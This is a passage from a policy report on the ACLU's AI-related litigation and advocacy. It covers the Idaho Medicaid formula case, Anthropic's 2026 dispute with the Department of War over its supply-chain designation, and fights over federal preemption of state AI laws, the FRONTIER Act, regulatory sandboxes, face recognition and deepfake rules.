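When the government makes the decision, people can also challenge it under the Constitution, without having to belong to a protected group. Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for help that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. Around 2011 the state began using a new formula to set each person's annual budget, and many budgets fell sharply. The state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho sued in 2012, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action for about 4,000 people.

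A court order gave the ACLU's experts access to the formula, which turned out to be badly made. Idaho had built it from past spending records but had discarded most of them as incomplete or unreliable, and had not fixed problems that its own testing revealed. In 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula arbitrarily deprived people of benefits and that the state had not given them a fair way to challenge the result. Idaho settled and agreed to develop a new system.

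The ruling rested on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from taking property without due process of law. Courts treat a benefit as property when the law entitles a person to it. How much process is due depends on how badly a mistake would hurt the person, how likely a further safeguard is to catch the mistake, and what the safeguard would cost the government.

Suppose a letter tells a woman only that her budget will fall from $60,000 to $45,000. She can appeal, but the letter doesn't explain the cut, so she has nothing specific to dispute. If it also says an assessor recorded her as able to bathe without help, her doctor can correct that error. If the formula is wrong, she needs to see it and probably needs an expert. Disclosing the formula is a small burden on a state compared with the harm of repeating the same mistake for thousands of people.

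Due process does not guarantee a generous budget, so Idaho could still lawfully spend less if it used a sound formula, explained the results, heard appeals properly and followed Medicaid's rules.

### The National Security Agency

Unlike the people in Idaho, who received a letter, someone whose messages an intelligence agency's software has flagged will probably never hear about it, and so cannot challenge it. The ACLU therefore sued the NSA under FOIA in April 2024 for its studies and plans on AI, including any assessment of the effects on civil liberties. The agency can withhold classified material, and a separate statute also lets it withhold most information about its activities.

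The suit appears to have yielded little, judging by the ACLU's later writing. In March 2026, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a technology policy group, described the NSA's plans for AI in an amicus brief that accompanied their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They based this description on a federal commission's 2021 report, not on documents from the suit. The two groups conceded that the public knows "relatively little" about how the government now uses AI tools.

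### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

They filed that brief in support of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software and could not directly see how the military used it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

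In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave it three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts. He also suggested that he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security, so that he could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

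Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. A formal designation followed on 3 March.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. It sued over the first in federal court in San Francisco. The second is a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review its use. The ACLU and CDT filed their brief there on 16 March.

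### The ACLU's two arguments

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for protected speech, even with a power it could lawfully use for another reason. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same without the speech.

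The ACLU and CDT accepted that the department could have declined to sign a deal, but argued that it had gone further and punished Anthropic for its public stance on AI safeguards. Most of their brief explained why that stance mattered to the public, focusing on surveillance rather than autonomous weapons.

Their argument about surveillance began with data that the government already buys. Phone apps and websites collect people's locations and browsing habits, and brokers sell the records. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department of War, has acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones, and its staff need only internal approval to search it. Such data often doesn't include names, but AI can match phones to their owners and combine the owners' movements with browsing records and social media posts. This work might otherwise take dozens of analysts weeks or months.

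Much of this may be lawful, so the ACLU thought a promise of "lawful" use offered little protection. A 1986 statute limits the government's power to demand records from communications companies but does not cover purchases from brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers *Carpenter*, the phone location case, narrow and says the ruling does not address purchases.

The ACLU and CDT also pointed out that the government has interpreted surveillance laws broadly and in secret. The NSA, for example, collected records of almost every American phone call for nearly a decade under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. People who try to challenge such programmes often cannot prove that the government watched them, or lose because the evidence is a state secret.

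The brief had strong evidence on data collection but less on what language models already do with the data, and much of its warning was a prediction. A supplier's contract is also a weak protection for the public, since the government can switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised its concerns. The ACLU and CDT cited a press report suggesting that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages. When it announced the brief, the ACLU called on Congress to act and backed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

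### The government's answer

The government said it had acted because of a contract term, not because of speech. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior department official, cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and the company's ability to change the model. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the software might stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

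In San Francisco, the government added that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if the company's speech were the problem. Thayer (2026) made a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that a company is free to criticise the government or turn down its business, but that courts must take seriously the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

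### Two courts disagree

In San Francisco, Judge Lin, who also heard the Workday case, temporarily blocked the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a fair hearing beforehand and misused the first statute.

On retaliation, she relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had complained in his memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had also given Anthropic a high security clearance while the same restrictions were in force, and described it as a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the department free to choose another supplier.

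On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military technology during a war. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, noting that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She concluded that the word does not cover a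 supplier that openly enforces its terms.

The majority agreed with the ACLU that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech. But it found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its advocacy. The department's motive decided the First Amendment claim, but the brief had covered it in much less detail than whether the advocacy was protected.

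The timing fits both accounts. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, and carried it out when the contract deadline expired. That order of events supports the government's account, although Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview about the dangers of AI surveillance and weapons. The ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic is harder to explain as a precaution about software, and it supports Judge Lin's finding. She was reviewing that ban, the president's order and a designation, while the D.C. Circuit ruled only on the department's use of the 2018 law and said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the other statute.

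For now, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, while Judge Lin's ruling blocks most of the wider measures. The government's appeal against her March order has been on hold in the Ninth Circuit. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

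## Positions on federal and state AI bills

When the ACLU backed Anthropic, it also called on Congress to restrict the government's purchases of personal data. In much of its other work on federal AI bills, the ACLU has tried to stop Congress and the president from taking power away from the states through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

### Floors and ceilings

Federal law overrides state law when Congress validly says so, or when the two conflict. Congress can choose how much state law to displace. For example, the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and most states require more. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, by contrast, stops states from adding their own rules on fares and routes.

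If Congress required employers to tell job applicants when software screens them, a state might also require a yearly test of that software for bias. The state's test would survive if the federal law set only a minimum standard (a floor), but applicants would get only the notice if the law barred states from requiring more (a ceiling). Congress could also block the state law without passing any rule of its own, leaving applicants with neither.

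### The ACLU's argument

The ACLU argues that removing state laws against harmful AI would leave people unprotected, because Congress has mostly not passed its own. The ACLU quoted its AI lobbyist, Jina John, as saying in June 2026 that governors and state legislatures had been trying to protect Americans, "and largely not Congress or the president".

Both Republican and Democratic states have passed AI laws. Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, pointed to Utah, which in 2024 required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI and a year later added rules for mental health chatbots. But some AI laws have done little so far. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. City officials checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

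Congress has done little about AI, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent.

Preemption would leave people with their right not to suffer discrimination. Cody Venzke, an ACLU lawyer, noted in a question-and-answer article by the ACLU (2026) that federal discrimination law applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Preemption would mostly remove the newer duties to notify people, test software and keep records, which give people some of the best ways to discover discrimination.

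### The case for one national rule

In his executive order of December 2025, President Trump complains of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which he says is especially hard on start-ups. He also says that some states regulate beyond their borders and that the country is in a race with its adversaries. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, make a more moderate case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They credit several states with serious work but argue that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines".

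Fifty laws can differ without conflicting, and a company can often satisfy two disclosure laws by following the stricter one. But it still has to pay someone to read all fifty, and that cost is a much greater burden for a start-up with ten employees than for Google.

A better objection to state regulation is that if companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, California can end up setting the rules for the whole country, although only about 12 percent of Americans live there and nobody else can vote for its legislature. The courts are unlikely to prevent this. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to strike down California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the affected farms were in other states. Opponents of this kind of influence therefore need Congress to act.

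The national security argument is persuasive for the most capable models. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous in every state, and federal agencies have the classified knowledge to test for that danger. But the argument has very little to do with a hiring test in Denver or a Medicaid formula in Idaho. Wanting a single national rule also doesn't justify blocking state laws before Congress has written one.

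### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for 10 years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The ACLU often cites this vote, along with the opposition of 17 Republican governors.

The margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. A proposed compromise had collapsed the day before, and even Ted Cruz, the Senate's main supporter of the moratorium, voted to remove the moratorium. By November, Republicans were again seeking support for similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. The ACLU says that Congress has "twice overwhelmingly rejected" preemption, but only the first attempt came to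 a vote.

Meanwhile, the administration was trying to limit state AI laws without Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Federal Communications Commission to review those laws and proposed steering AI funding away from states with strict ones. Venzke replied in an ACLU statement that the president was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress".

The same objection applies to the executive order Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

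Venzke is right that a president cannot cancel a state law by order, and that a federal agency can override one only with power Congress has given it. But the administration can sue, and a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before any judge rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before a court had decided either suit, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notice requirements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new law dropped many important testing and safety requirements. The suits may not have been decisive, since Polis had wanted changes from the day he signed the original law.

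The order's other results are still proposals. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for broad preemption in a framework that leaves regulation to existing agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override an act like Colorado's where they conflict. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would not bind the courts, though it could discourage states from legislating.

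### Developing AI and deploying it

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named some of the laws affected. They included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, part of a California law on watermarks, and the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Federal rules, which state attorneys general could have enforced, would have replaced the safety laws.

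The ACLU said the draft would "largely prohibit states from regulating AI developers" and could block laws on subjects including privacy, discrimination and safety. How much it would block depends on where AI development ends and deployment begins.

If a hiring test marks down deaf applicants, a state could still punish an employer for using it, since that is deployment, but could not tell the developer how to train the software. A law that bars a developer from selling a hiring test without first checking it for bias is harder to classify. It regulates a sale, but the developer can comply only by testing the product before it is finished. The developer would call that a rule about development, and a judge might agree. Many companies also both develop and deploy AI. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service.

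The word "specifically" limits the draft, because a general privacy or discrimination law that covers every business does not specifically regulate AI development. The ACLU was therefore giving the clause its broadest reading. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) went further and called the measure a federal ban on state AI regulation, which omits the exception for use and deployment.

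Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a more precise criticism. He told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". If a new danger appeared in the second year, a state could not change what developers must do in response.

The sponsors narrowed the draft and introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

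The change won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. The ACLU does not appear to have published a position on the new bill. The ACLU's June objection about discrimination law is much weaker against this version, although courts could still interpret "AI developers" broadly.

In November, Trahan proposed turning the bill's preemption into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. That would meet Carson's objection, but it could be unclear which laws are more protective. For example, federal law might give developers three days to report an incident, while a state gives them one day but covers fewer companies.

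The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and neither chamber has passed it. It and every other unpassed federal bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors can reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control.

### Waivers for AI tests

Section 509 of the Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill, would let companies running "AI test projects" seek waivers from any rule made by a federal financial regulator. The ACLU said on 15 September 2026 that the waivers could cover rules on privacy, security and civil rights.

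One example is the notice a lender must send when it turns someone down. Without it, a woman denied a loan by an experimental program might never learn that the program used an outdated debt, or that it tended to reject people like her.

Supporters of such schemes, often called regulatory sandboxes, argue that companies and regulators need to try new products to learn which old rules still make sense. That is a reasonable argument for waiving a paperwork requirement, but a much weaker one for waiving a rule that protects the people in the experiment, who may not know they are in one. The ACLU overstated its case when it said that companies could run these tests "without oversight", because they would first have to ask a regulator for a waiver.

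The Senate voted the same day on whether to take up the Clarity Act. The motion got 49 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Stablecoin Insider's *Thune Files Cloture on CLARITY Act, Setting Up September 15 Vote* (2026). The ACLU deserves little of the credit for the motion's failure, because most of the dispute was about cryptocurrency, including whether companies could pay rewards to people who hold digital dollars.

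### What the ACLU wants Congress to pass

The ACLU supports the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025. The bill covers algorithms used in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It would ban discriminatory uses, including those with an unjustified disparate impact, and require independent audits before and after a company puts a system into use. It would also allow individuals to sue.

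The bill's audits would fix a weakness in the ACLU's own cases. D.K.'s lawyers, for example, had to file her complaint against Intuit and HireVue without seeing how the software worked. Under the bill, an audit would exist before anyone filed a complaint, and enforcement would not depend entirely on a federal agency. Businesses object that audits are expensive and that any large set of decisions will show some differences between groups. Neither chamber has passed the bill.

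The ACLU has supported a bill to stop federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress expressly allows it. It also backs the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which would limit face scans at airports and make them easier to refuse. In February 2026, Markey and other Democrats introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban immigration agents from using face recognition and let people sue over violations. That right to sue would remove the main obstacle to damages claims over Mobile Fortify, the agents' phone app. None of the three bills has become law.

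The ACLU also wants to ban automatic licence plate readers, which record passing cars and let police search their movements. In September 2026 it announced that Chad Marlow, a senior policy counsel, would argue for a ban at a Senate hearing on Flock, a large supplier. The ACLU may not need Congress on this issue, because by its count more than 200 cities had already ended contracts with Flock and similar companies that year.

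### Two fights in the states

The ACLU backed a 2019 California law that kept face recognition out of police body cameras for three years. After that law expired, a 2024 bill, AB 1814, proposed barring police from making an arrest based only on a face match. ACLU California Action, which lobbies for the state's affiliates, opposed the bill as too weak.

AB 1814 would still have allowed many of the known wrongful arrests, because police had a line-up identification as well as a face recognition match. The ACLU also feared that the bill would give official approval to a technology it wants to ban. The bill failed, and the session ended with no statewide limit on police face recognition. Whether that was better than a weak limit depends on how likely a ban was.

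The Massachusetts affiliate has been more willing to accept regulation short of a ban. A 2020 state law requires police to get a court order for most facial recognition searches. The affiliate's Kade Crockford then served on a state commission that recommended going further by requiring a warrant, having the state police run searches centrally, and banning live tracking of people in public. The affiliate supports a bill that would put those recommendations into law. Legislators refiled it in 2025.

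### Free speech

The ACLU is much more cautious when a bill regulates what people say with AI. In January 2024, Sarah Hunt-Blackwell of the ACLU of Georgia testified on a state bill against deceptive election deepfakes. She asked legislators to remove the criminal penalties and to protect news organisations that show a fake in order to report on it. The session ended before the bill could pass.

ACLU lawyers argue that the First Amendment broadly protects lies about politics, whatever tool produces them, and that existing laws already cover fraud and defamation. But a defamation suit can take years, too long to prevent the immediate damage from a fake released two days before an election. A ban on deceptive content, however, also gives officials a way to target satire. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on election deepfakes after a maker of parody videos challenged it.

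The ACLU raised similar concerns about the No AI FRAUD Act, a 2024 federal bill that would have given people a property right in their voice and likeness. Actors and musicians want such a right because they can lose work to cloned voices. But a broad right could also let a politician sue over an impression or a documentary. A narrower bill could require consent for commercial replicas and exempt commentary.

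Age checks raise a different speech problem, because a website must ask adults to prove who they are in order to keep children out. The ACLU represented the challengers to a Texas law requiring such checks on pornographic websites, and lost at the Supreme Court in June 2025. Senators have since proposed age checks for companion chatbots in the GUARD Act. The ACLU's argument may be stronger against that bill, because the Court relied on children having no right to see the material on the pornographic sites, while most chatbot output is lawful for them to read.

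Venzke also warned that the AI Action Plan could censor what AI can say about race, gender or climate, because it would require federal contractors to supply AI "free from top-down ideological bias".

These positions are reasonably consistent with the ACLU's support for audits and notices. A bank that uses a program to refuse someone a loan is making a kind of decision that the state has long regulated, while a parody video expresses an opinion. Some cases fall in between, such as faceprinting, which Clearview argued was speech.

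### Catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. The ACLU touched on related issues in two statements in 2026. In June it listed "AI safety laws" among the state protections that the Great American AI Act could block, and John said states must be able to ensure that AI is "safe and trustworthy". In September, while opposing the Clarity Act's waivers, she noted that AI leaders were "warning of catastrophic risks".

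Neither statement mentions SB 53 or takes a position on its requirements. In June the ACLU defended states' power to pass safety laws, which it could do without supporting any particular law. In September, John used the warnings to argue against looser rules for financial companies, but did not say whether she agreed with the warnings. When ACLU staff explained in January why AI needs more regulation, they talked about jobs, loans, medical appointments and public benefits.

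The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. The bill would also bar federal officials from restricting a model on those grounds in any other way. After the Anthropic dispute, the ACLU has good reason to say more about both the power to suspend models and the limits on it.
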